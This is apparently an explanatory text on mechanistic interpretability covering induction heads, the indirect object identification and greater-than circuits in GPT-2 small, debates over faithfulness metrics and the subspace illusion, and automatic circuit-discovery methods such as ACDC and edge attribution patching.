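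Repetition in the training text makes induction useful for prediction. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of passages with repeated token pairs but kept batch size and context length fixed, induction heads became stronger but did not appear significantly earlier. Models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads. In partly artificial text, the results also depended on how reliably the first token of a pair was followed by the same second token when it recurred.

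Muşat and colleagues explained mathematically how a simplified transformer learns to recall which label belongs to an item. They proved that training could change the weights in only 19 independent ways. In practice only three of these mattered, one for each step the induction head performs: retrieving the item before each label, matching it with the final item, and outputting the label. The head formed slightly faster when only these three could change. The three always develop in the same order, and the total time they take grows with the square of the context length. The proofs assume that all weights start at zero and that the data have no preferred direction, which isn't true of a real language model.

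*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) gives direct evidence that the two layers work together. The paper trained a small transformer on a similar task, and the model's loss dropped suddenly as induction circuits formed. After that, cutting the first-layer heads' direct connection to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent, although the same heads had contributed directly earlier in training.

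An induction circuit can speed up later training in a larger model. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) first trained a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters on 100 million words of English. They then replaced its tokeniser, embeddings and output layer and trained it on new text. After 30 million words, its perplexity (the exponential of its loss) was 70.9, compared with 88.4 for a model that started from random weights.

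To find the source of the advantage, they copied parts of the first model into random models. Copying its first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads recovered 79 per cent of the gain, and resetting these same parts in the full model left only 6 per cent. Copying the first layer with six random heads recovered 37 per cent. The heads did little without the first layer, whose MLP adds a constant vector that they depend on.

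Fittschen and colleagues also wrote an induction circuit by hand into a randomly initialized model, without copying any trained weights. This model reached a perplexity of 70.5, so the early advantage came from the circuit's function and did not require stored knowledge of English. Most of this advantage disappeared once ordinary models formed their own circuits.

The positions of induction heads are largely accidental, like those of the previous-token heads that Trott studied. Training the same randomly initialised body three times, with new embeddings, data order and tokeniser, gave three sets of induction heads with no overlap. When the starting model already had a circuit, it mostly stayed in the same place during training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 3-billion-parameter model that grew during training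 by duplicating layers. Its twelve strongest induction heads all came from four heads in the original four-layer model.

### Copying or learning from examples

"In-context learning" often means few-shot learning, which is more specific than lower loss late in a text. The prompt contains several examples of a task, such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", and the model has to apply the same rule to a new word. Simple copying cannot produce an answer that does not appear in the prompt.

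In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then patched this average into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer. The comparison covered twelve models, including all four sizes of GPT-2 and seven sizes of Pythia.

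In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2 per cent on both measures. But heads that scored high on one measure still tended to score fairly high on the other, so ablating the top induction heads can also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations, excluding any head that ranked in the top 2 per cent on the other measure.

After this correction, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

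The result was different for the loss difference, the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, including GPT-2 small, removing either type had little more effect than removing random heads.

Induction heads thus help larger models use repetition in a text, but the evidence that they drive few-shot learning in those models is weak. However, the test somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected these by their causal effect on few-shot tasks, though not the same tasks as in the final test. They selected induction heads only by their attention to random tokens.

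Induction may still help models learn to use examples. In Pythia, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000 of 143,000. Many of the function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. Removing induction heads from a finished model cannot test this, since they may have mattered only earlier in training.

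### Other recurring heads in GPT-2

Researchers label a head by its layer and number, both counted from zero, so head 4.11 is the twelfth head in the fifth layer. Wang and colleagues identified heads 2.2 and 4.11 as previous-token heads in GPT-2 small. A previous-token head in Fittschen and colleagues' model, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small, gave 99 per cent of its attention to the preceding token.

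Duplicate-token heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. Wang and colleagues found three in GPT-2 small (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0). They can form in the first layer because the two embeddings contain the information needed for a match. Such heads could also supply the earlier position in GPT-2's second induction mechanism.

A successor head attends to a token from an ordered sequence, such as "Monday" or "3", and raises the logit of the next one, "Tuesday" or "4". Its OV circuit therefore changes the token instead of copying it. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found these heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2.

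Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of a token that has already occurred. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components may favour " love" because it is in the text. A copy-suppression head attends back to " love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for " war". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributed 76.9 per cent of the effect of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small to this mechanism. Olsson and colleagues had earlier noticed heads in their larger models that matched prefixes as induction heads do, but reduced the logit of the token they attended to.

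Many heads, including over half of those in GPT-2 medium, put much of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to copy. In the worked example, a head with no match would spread its attention evenly over all five positions and copy a mixture of their tokens.

A modest score for the start token prevents this. If S scores 3, it receives 83 per cent of the attention when there is no match, but a match with a score of 6 still receives 95 per cent. Elhage and colleagues observed that the value vectors at these resting positions are small, so the head adds little to the stream. They therefore recommend multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector before interpreting an attention map.

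Attention sinks and induction heads need not form at the same time. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about 1 billion parameters through training. In those trained on DCLM, a web corpus, one appeared after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens as the other.

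## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

In 2022 Wang and colleagues showed how previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads work with other heads in GPT-2 small to perform indirect object identification (IOI). Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the model should predict " Mary", the indirect object, and not " John", the subject.

### The task and the measure

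The prompts come from 15 templates, filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every name, place and object is a single token, so prompts from the same template line up position by position. Each template also has a version with the first two names swapped, so the right answer can be either the first or the second name in the sentence.

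Four token positions matter most: the indirect object (IO, "Mary"), the first and second mentions of the subject (S1 and S2, "John"), and the last token (END, "to"), where the model makes its prediction. The main measure is the logit difference between the two names, $z_{IO} - z_{S}$. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small scored the right name higher in 99.3 per cent of prompts and gave it an average probability of 49 per cent.

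Other papers give lower accuracies. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, reports 79.7 per cent on its own prompts. Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule, since a model can rank " Mary" above " John" and still rank another word, such as " the", above both.

### The algorithm and its 26 heads

Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm in three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. In GPT-2 small, this process begins at S2, where duplicate-token heads attend back to S1 and record its position. Induction heads produce the same result by attending to "went", the token after S1. They attend there because previous-token heads have copied information about "John" to that token.

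S-inhibition heads then move this information from S2 to END, where it enters the queries of the name mover heads. The name movers attend to earlier names and copy them to the output. The added information makes them attend less to "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

| Class | Heads | Active at | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after S1 | Copy information about S1 one position forward |
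| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Attend to S1 and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Attend to the token after S1 and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Turn the name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Attend to the remaining name and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
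| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

The negative name movers lower the probability of the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that they make the model less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong. One of these heads, 10.7, is the copy-suppression head that later researchers studied in detail.

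The list of heads in the circuit varies between publications. The conference-page abstract for Wang and colleagues' paper gives 28 heads instead of 26. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026), which found the circuit missing from the smaller DistilGPT-2, counts heads 10.6 and 11.2 as name movers.

Wang and colleagues left every MLP in place, so the 26 heads are also only part of the computation. Removing the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Removing any one of the others has little effect, but removing all of the others together lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the model prefers the wrong name. The paper leaves open what the MLPs contribute.

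### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, so it cannot tell a direct influence from one that passes through other heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate the two. It measures how a sender, here one attention head, affects chosen receivers, such as the queries of the name movers. With head 8.6 as the sender, the procedure is:

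1. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and save those activations too. This prompt has no repeated name.
3. Run the original prompt again. Give head 8.6 its output from the second prompt and hold every other head at its original output, but recompute the MLPs and layer normalisations. Save the queries that the name movers would compute from this mixture.
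4. Run the original prompt once more, insert only the saved queries, and let everything after them run normally.

The effect of the path is the resulting change in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts:

$$\text{effect}(h \to R) = \mathbb{E}\big[(z_{IO}-z_S)_{\text{patched}} - (z_{IO}-z_S)_{\text{original}}\big]$$

In step 3, the change in head 8.6 cannot reach the name movers through another head because all other heads are frozen. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the same procedure measures the sender's direct effect on the logits.

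Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits. Patching the paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the logits sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching the paths from 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three heads gave IO an average of 59 per cent of their attention. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the vectors of many names by each head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

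The researchers next investigated what makes the name movers attend to IO. Four heads had a large effect through the name movers' queries: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four paths at once moved attention from IO to S1. These S-inhibition heads mostly attend to S2, so the researchers then patched paths into their values at that position. This identified heads 0.1 and 3.0, which attend to S1, and the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, which attend to the token after S1. Patching paths into the induction heads' keys identified the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. The researchers also included heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which have less clear attention patterns, because of their effect through the S-inhibition heads' keys.

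The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers' attention away from the word "John" or away from the place where it first occurred. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues built prompts that changed one or both, and patched in the outputs of all four heads from those prompts. For example, swapping the first two names reverses the position signal but leaves "John" as the repeated name. The table gives the logit difference after each patch.

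| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with an average error of 7 per cent of the original logit difference:

$$z_{IO}-z_S \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

$P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The position signal probably encodes the distance between S1 and S2, since patching from prompts with longer openings but the same distance changed nothing.

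Induction heads normally raise the logit of the token they attend to, but in this circuit their output serves as a pointer to S1. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce this output.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of the circuit, because the heads with large effects may not be enough to do the task, and the list of heads may be incomplete. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when they ablate every head outside $C$. To ablate a head, they replace its output with its average over prompts that use the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps the grammar of the sentence.

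The first test, faithfulness, asks whether the circuit performs like the model:

$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

The gap was 0.46, or 13 per cent of 3.56. Papers usually quote the result as 87 per cent faithfulness.

A circuit can pass this test and still be missing a large part of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two independent copies of a circuit, either of which is enough. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads $K$:

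$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)| \quad\text{should be small for every } K\subseteq C$$

In the example, if $K$ is the copy the researcher found, removing $K$ leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still does the task.

The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, too many to test. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which added heads to $K$ one at a time to widen the gap, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by the strictest test Wang and colleagues used. They could not explain the sets the search found, which mixed heads from several classes (one contained 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2).

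Minimality checks for unnecessary heads. For every head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other circuit heads such that removing $v$ as well makes a difference:

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

If the other three S-inhibition heads have already been removed, removing head 8.10 lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, a score of 22 per cent of $F(M)$. For the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the logit difference falls only from 0.45 to 0.41, or about 1 per cent. Every head passed the test, but the test was easy to pass because the researchers could choose a different $K$ for each head.

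Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative name movers or the three less clear heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete, but under the greedy search it did about as badly as the full circuit. A small faithfulness gap is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains everything the model uses.

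### Backup heads and self-repair

Ablating all three name movers together reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, although Wang and colleagues had expected the model to fail. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now wrote the right name to the output. The negative name movers also reduced the logit difference by less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to increase it.

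They kept eight of these heads as backup name movers, using a 2 per cent effect as the cut-off. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resemble ordinary name movers, while 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the subject, and 9.7 attends to S2 and lowers its logit.

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small had backup attention heads because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors redundancy. They did not test this, and it was also unclear to them how the backup heads worked.

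Researchers now call such compensation self-repair. Because of it, a small ablation effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and removing it causes later heads to add 1.8 more. The ablation then lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, even though the head contributes 2 in the intact model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work in which McGrath and colleagues found the same problem when patching whole components in large language models.

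Path patching to the logits avoids this error because the later heads stay frozen and cannot compensate. It measures what a head contributes directly in the intact model, whereas ablation measures how well the model performs without that head. The name movers supply most of the answer in the intact model, but the model can still do the task without them, so it does not "need" them in that sense.

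### When the faithfulness score depends on the method

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit, which they called the most studied in any language model. They kept the circuit fixed, varied the testing method, and measured the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovered.

| Change to the test | Measured faithfulness |
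|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more prompts with unrelated names | Higher |
| Test only prompts where the subject comes first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

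Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those positions, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. They found this result troubling because their test best matches the original hypothesis.

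The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 89 per cent, while averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which hides how much the circuit varies between prompts. On single prompts, some scores reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.

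Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations outside the circuit with averages from similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the name. If those activations were set to zero instead, the circuit would also have to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Neither choice is wrong, but a faithfulness score of 87 per cent means little without knowing which was used. The choice matters less to the evidence for the name movers, because their attention patterns and copying behaviour do not depend on the faithfulness score.

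A circuit's measured size also depends on the faithfulness score it is required to reach. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), the standard model needed 1,000 connections to reach 85 per cent faithfulness on this task, 4,000 to reach 90 per cent and 16,000 to reach 95 per cent.

### The subspace illusion

The S-inhibition heads pass on a signal with two main values, since the subject is either the first or the second name in the sentence. A single direction in the model's activations could encode it. Makelov and colleagues looked for this direction with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a unit vector $v$ that changes the output as intended when patched. For activations $h_A$ and $h_B$ from two prompts, patching along $v$ gives:

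$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + \big((h_A-h_B)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

They used a tiny network to show how such a search can mislead. The network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs their sum weighted by $0$, $2$ and $1$. The output is always $x$, carried by the third value. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

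Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which ignores the third value, changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. The patch uses variation in the disconnected first value to activate the dormant second one, so it only appears to have found where the network stores its input.

Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 output values, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues searched the MLP in layer 8 (counting from zero) and the residual stream after that layer. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but plays no significant part in the circuit. They measured the percentage by which a patch lowers the logit difference. A value above 100 per cent means that the average logit difference now favours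 the wrong name.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

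In the residual stream, the "disconnected part" of a direction is the component that cannot affect the name movers' queries. The direction found there hardly depends on this component, and Makelov and colleagues accept that direction as real. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model. They concluded that patching along the MLP direction had created a pathway the model does not normally use.

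In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the test to the third hidden value of the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true pathway. Removing the part of that direction that has no effect on the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. The patch from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct pathway. Wu and colleagues see directions with a disconnected part as an ordinary result of how activations vary.

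They also doubted that there was an effect to explain. The MLP patch changed 4.2 per cent of predictions on a task that GPT-2 performs with 91.6 per cent accuracy, which they would call a failed search. The logit difference can exaggerate small changes. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference drops by about half but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that reducing the logit difference by half is a large effect for a single component, since three such components would change the prediction.

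The reply shows that losing the effect when the disconnected part is removed does not prove an illusion. It is less convincing on the other evidence. Patching the whole MLP moves the output slightly the other way. Makelov and colleagues also found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, and a direction found that way can hardly reveal what the trained layer does.

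However, comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching its whole component is not decisive by itself. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching the accepted direction in the residual stream also has a larger effect than patching the whole stream. The size of the patch is not a useful warning sign either, because it is never larger than the difference between the two natural activations.

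The two groups agree on where the position signal is. Wu and colleagues found it in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching one direction gave the intended prediction about 70 per cent of the time. No single head in that layer was enough. Head 8.6 alone scored 0 per cent, and 8.6 and 8.10 together scored less than 20 per cent, although leaving out these two lowered the success rate the most. The signal seems to be spread over more heads than the four in the S-inhibition class.

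### Prompts that should defeat the algorithm

Wang and colleagues used their explanation to design prompts that should make the model fail. Between the two parts of a prompt, they inserted a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit in 23 per cent of cases. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the average difference was 3.64 and the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not explain the drop.

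The drop supports the claim that GPT-2 small relies on detecting repetition. But an algorithm that discards every repeated name would have no name left to output here, and the model still preferred "Mary" about 77 per cent of the time. The three-step description must therefore be incomplete, at least for these prompts. The same heads may respond differently when both names are repeated, or the model may rely on heads that it did not use on the original templates. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis did not cover.

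### The same task in a tiny model

The task needs far fewer components than GPT-2 small uses. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained models with no MLPs or layer normalisation on sequences such as "John Mary John", with a marker at each end. The models had to output the name that occurs once. The data had six names and 60 possible sequences, and the residual stream had eight dimensions.

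With one layer and one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about one half, but with two heads it was always right. One head attends to the first two names and raises both logits. The other compares them with the third name, raising the logit of the right answer and lowering that of the wrong one. For example, if the first head adds 1 to both names and the second adds 1 to "Mary" and subtracts 1 from "John", the totals are 2 for "Mary" and 0 for "John". The real heads do not separate these roles so cleanly. Without position vectors, accuracy fell to about 70 per cent.

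Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. Its second head uses the first head's output mainly through queries and keys. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small instead receive the repetition signal mainly through their values, so quite different circuits can produce the same behaviour.

Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit is so elaborate because its heads also serve many other tasks. The experiment can't confirm this, because the tiny models differ from GPT-2 in almost every other respect. Each training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the two-head model's perfect accuracy does not show that it would handle unseen sequences.

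## Other circuits and the automatic search for them

Wang and colleagues did not determine what the MLPs contribute to name completion in GPT-2 small. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes another circuit in the same model, in which the MLPs perform most of the computation. The study used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation.

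### The greater-than circuit

The prompts combine 120 nouns with start years whose last two digits, $YY$, form a separate token. If $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit answer $y$, the score is:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y>YY}p_y-\sum_{y\le YY}p_y$$

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 per cent over 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered "99" would also score well, so the researchers checked how sharply the probabilities rose at the start year. On average, GPT-2 small gave the year just after the start year a probability 6 percentage points higher than the year just before it.

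They found the circuit with path patching. Their corrupted prompts have a start year ending in "01", so a component that favours years after the start year now favours nearly all years, including many that are too early for the original prompt. Patching direct paths to the logits pointed to the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and to head 9.1. An MLP cannot read other positions, so some heads must bring it the start year. Tracing paths into the MLPs added heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. For a war that began in 1732, the circuit works as follows:

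1. At the last position, the heads attend to "32" and copy it. Multiplying their output by the unembedding matrix gives "32" a higher score than any other token.
2. MLP 8 mainly passes information to the later MLPs. Patching its paths through them lowered performance by 39 per cent, and patching its direct path to the logits lowered it by 14 per cent.
3. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after 32, and MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 of them.

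The first step resembles induction, because the prompt ends in "17", and the earlier "17" came just before "32". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also induction heads in the name-completion circuit. But copying alone would favour "32", which is a wrong answer.

No single neuron in MLP 10 can produce the right pattern. Each neuron adds a fixed set of scores to the logits, and its activation only makes them larger or smaller, but the cut-off between valid and invalid years has to move with the start year. When Hanna and colleagues added up the contributions of the ten most important neurons, the sum roughly separated the valid years from the invalid ones.

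To test the circuit, they gave the original prompt only to its paths and the "01" prompt to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7 per cent, which they report as 89.5 per cent of the original performance. When they swapped the two inputs, the difference fell to −36.6 per cent.

How the MLPs compare numbers is less clear. Their input vectors are ordered by start year, like a number line the model could use, but ablating the dimensions that show this order had little effect on performance. Removing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only to 64.7 per cent.

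The circuit also works on some other prompts. It recovers 88.9 per cent of performance on price ranges, but only 67.8 per cent on lists of rising years, where GPT-2 also uses MLP 7 and two more heads. On "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts start years after 1732. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorised answers and a general ability to compare numbers.

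### Three more circuits

Researchers have described circuits for several other short tasks in GPT-2 small. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) compared some of these circuits with ones from an automatic search.

| Task | Example and answer | Components named earlier | Evidence from the automatic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" → " he" | 7 | Found all 7 |
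| Acronyms | "The Federal Reserve Board (FR" → "B" | 8 heads | Found 7 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The author near the cars" → " is" | 12 | Found 11 |

Ablating any of the three automatic circuits destroyed the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size could not reproduce it. However, the comparison counts only missing components, not extra ones. The automatic pronoun circuit had 628 connections, so it could include many components that the earlier description lacks. That description came from a hackathon report whose title calls the circuit preliminary.

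### Testing one edge at a time

Finding a circuit by hand takes many rounds of patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated these rounds with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The researcher still has to choose the prompts, the measure and the units (such as heads and MLPs), and explain what the surviving components do.

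ACDC starts with the model's full graph $G$ and works backwards from the output:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Take one edge $e$ that enters the current node and replace the signal it carries with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities of the remaining graph $H$ now differ from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

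$$D(G\,\|\,H)=\sum_t P_G(t)\ln\frac{P_G(t)}{P_H(t)}$$

4. Remove the edge for good if the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$:

$$D(G\,\|\,H\setminus e)-D(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

5. Repeat for the other edges, then move to earlier nodes.

With $\tau=0.01$, ACDC drops an edge if removing it raises the divergence from 0.020 to 0.024, but keeps it if removing it raises the divergence to 0.050. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and they covered all five of the circuit's component types.

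This procedure never reconsiders a removed edge, which is a weakness when two heads do the same job. The output hardly changes when ACDC cuts the first head, and the second then looks essential. The resulting circuit contains only one of them, and which one depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one experiment.

The choice of corrupted activations matters too. Two of the test models were tiny transformers that implement a known algorithm, so the correct circuit was clear. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with ones from other prompts, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

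### Estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with an estimate from gradients. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the original prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one. Edge attribution patching estimates how much patching the edge from $u$ to a later component $v$ would change the measure $m$:

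$$\text{effect}(u\to v)\approx (z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

The gradient gives the rate at which $m$ changes when $v$'s input, $x_v$, changes very slightly, and the formula assumes that this rate holds for the whole change. Scoring every edge in the model takes two forward passes for the outputs and one backward pass for the gradients. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest effects. Averaged over the test tasks, this method matched the published circuits better than ACDC did.

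The estimate fails where the model's response is flat. Suppose $m$ equals an activation $a$ up to $a=2.5$ and then stays at 2.5. If $a$ is 5 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers $m$ by 2.5. But the gradient at 5 is zero, so the estimated effect of the edge is zero.

In 2024 Hanna and two other colleagues corrected this with integrated gradients, a change that *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes as a way to make the circuits more faithful. The variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $K$ points between the corrupted input $x'$ and the original input $x$:

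$$\text{effect}(u\to v)\approx (z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\right|_{x'+\frac{k}{K}(x-x')}$$

In the example, five points give gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimated effect is $-5\times0.4=-2$, close to the true −2.5. The correction requires $K$ backward passes instead of one. Khadka notes that the scores still correlate only weakly with the edges' true effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction.

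*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared such methods directly and confirmed that attribution is useful. But its results cast doubt on whether sparse autoencoder features help locate a variable that researchers already know to be involved, such as the position of a repeated name.

### One search policy for many behaviours

ACDC and attribution patching start from scratch for each behaviour. Khadka instead trained a single policy, a network that chooses which edges to cut, on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small: four variants each of name completion, greater-than and completing a Python function's documentation. At each step the policy can stop, cut up to 30 edges, or cut all remaining edges that leave one component. The full graph offers too many choices, so the policy is limited to the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest.

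Khadka measures faithfulness as $f=1-D/D_{cut}$, where $D$ is the circuit's divergence from the full model and $D_{cut}$ is the divergence with every edge cut. A perfect circuit scores 1. The reward for each step is the increase in:

$$\Phi=w\left(1-\frac{k}{3000}\right)-\lambda\max(0,\,f^*-f)$$

Here $k$ is the number of edges left and $f^*$ is the target faithfulness. The policy's reward rises as it cuts edges, but a large penalty applies once the circuit's faithfulness falls below $f^*$.

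Khadka then tried the policy on seven new behaviours. Without further training, its circuits scored 0.997 on gendered pronouns but only 0.826 on a simple syllogism. Eighty more training rounds on the syllogism raised that score to 0.92 and cut the circuit from 1,175 edges to 290. The table compares circuit sizes at a faithfulness of about 0.9 or more. In the last four rows, the policy's results include this extra training.

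| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG, better of two versions | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 445 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Missed 0.9 | 290 |
| Country and capital | Missed 0.9 (best 0.72) | 3,000 | 650 (0.89) |

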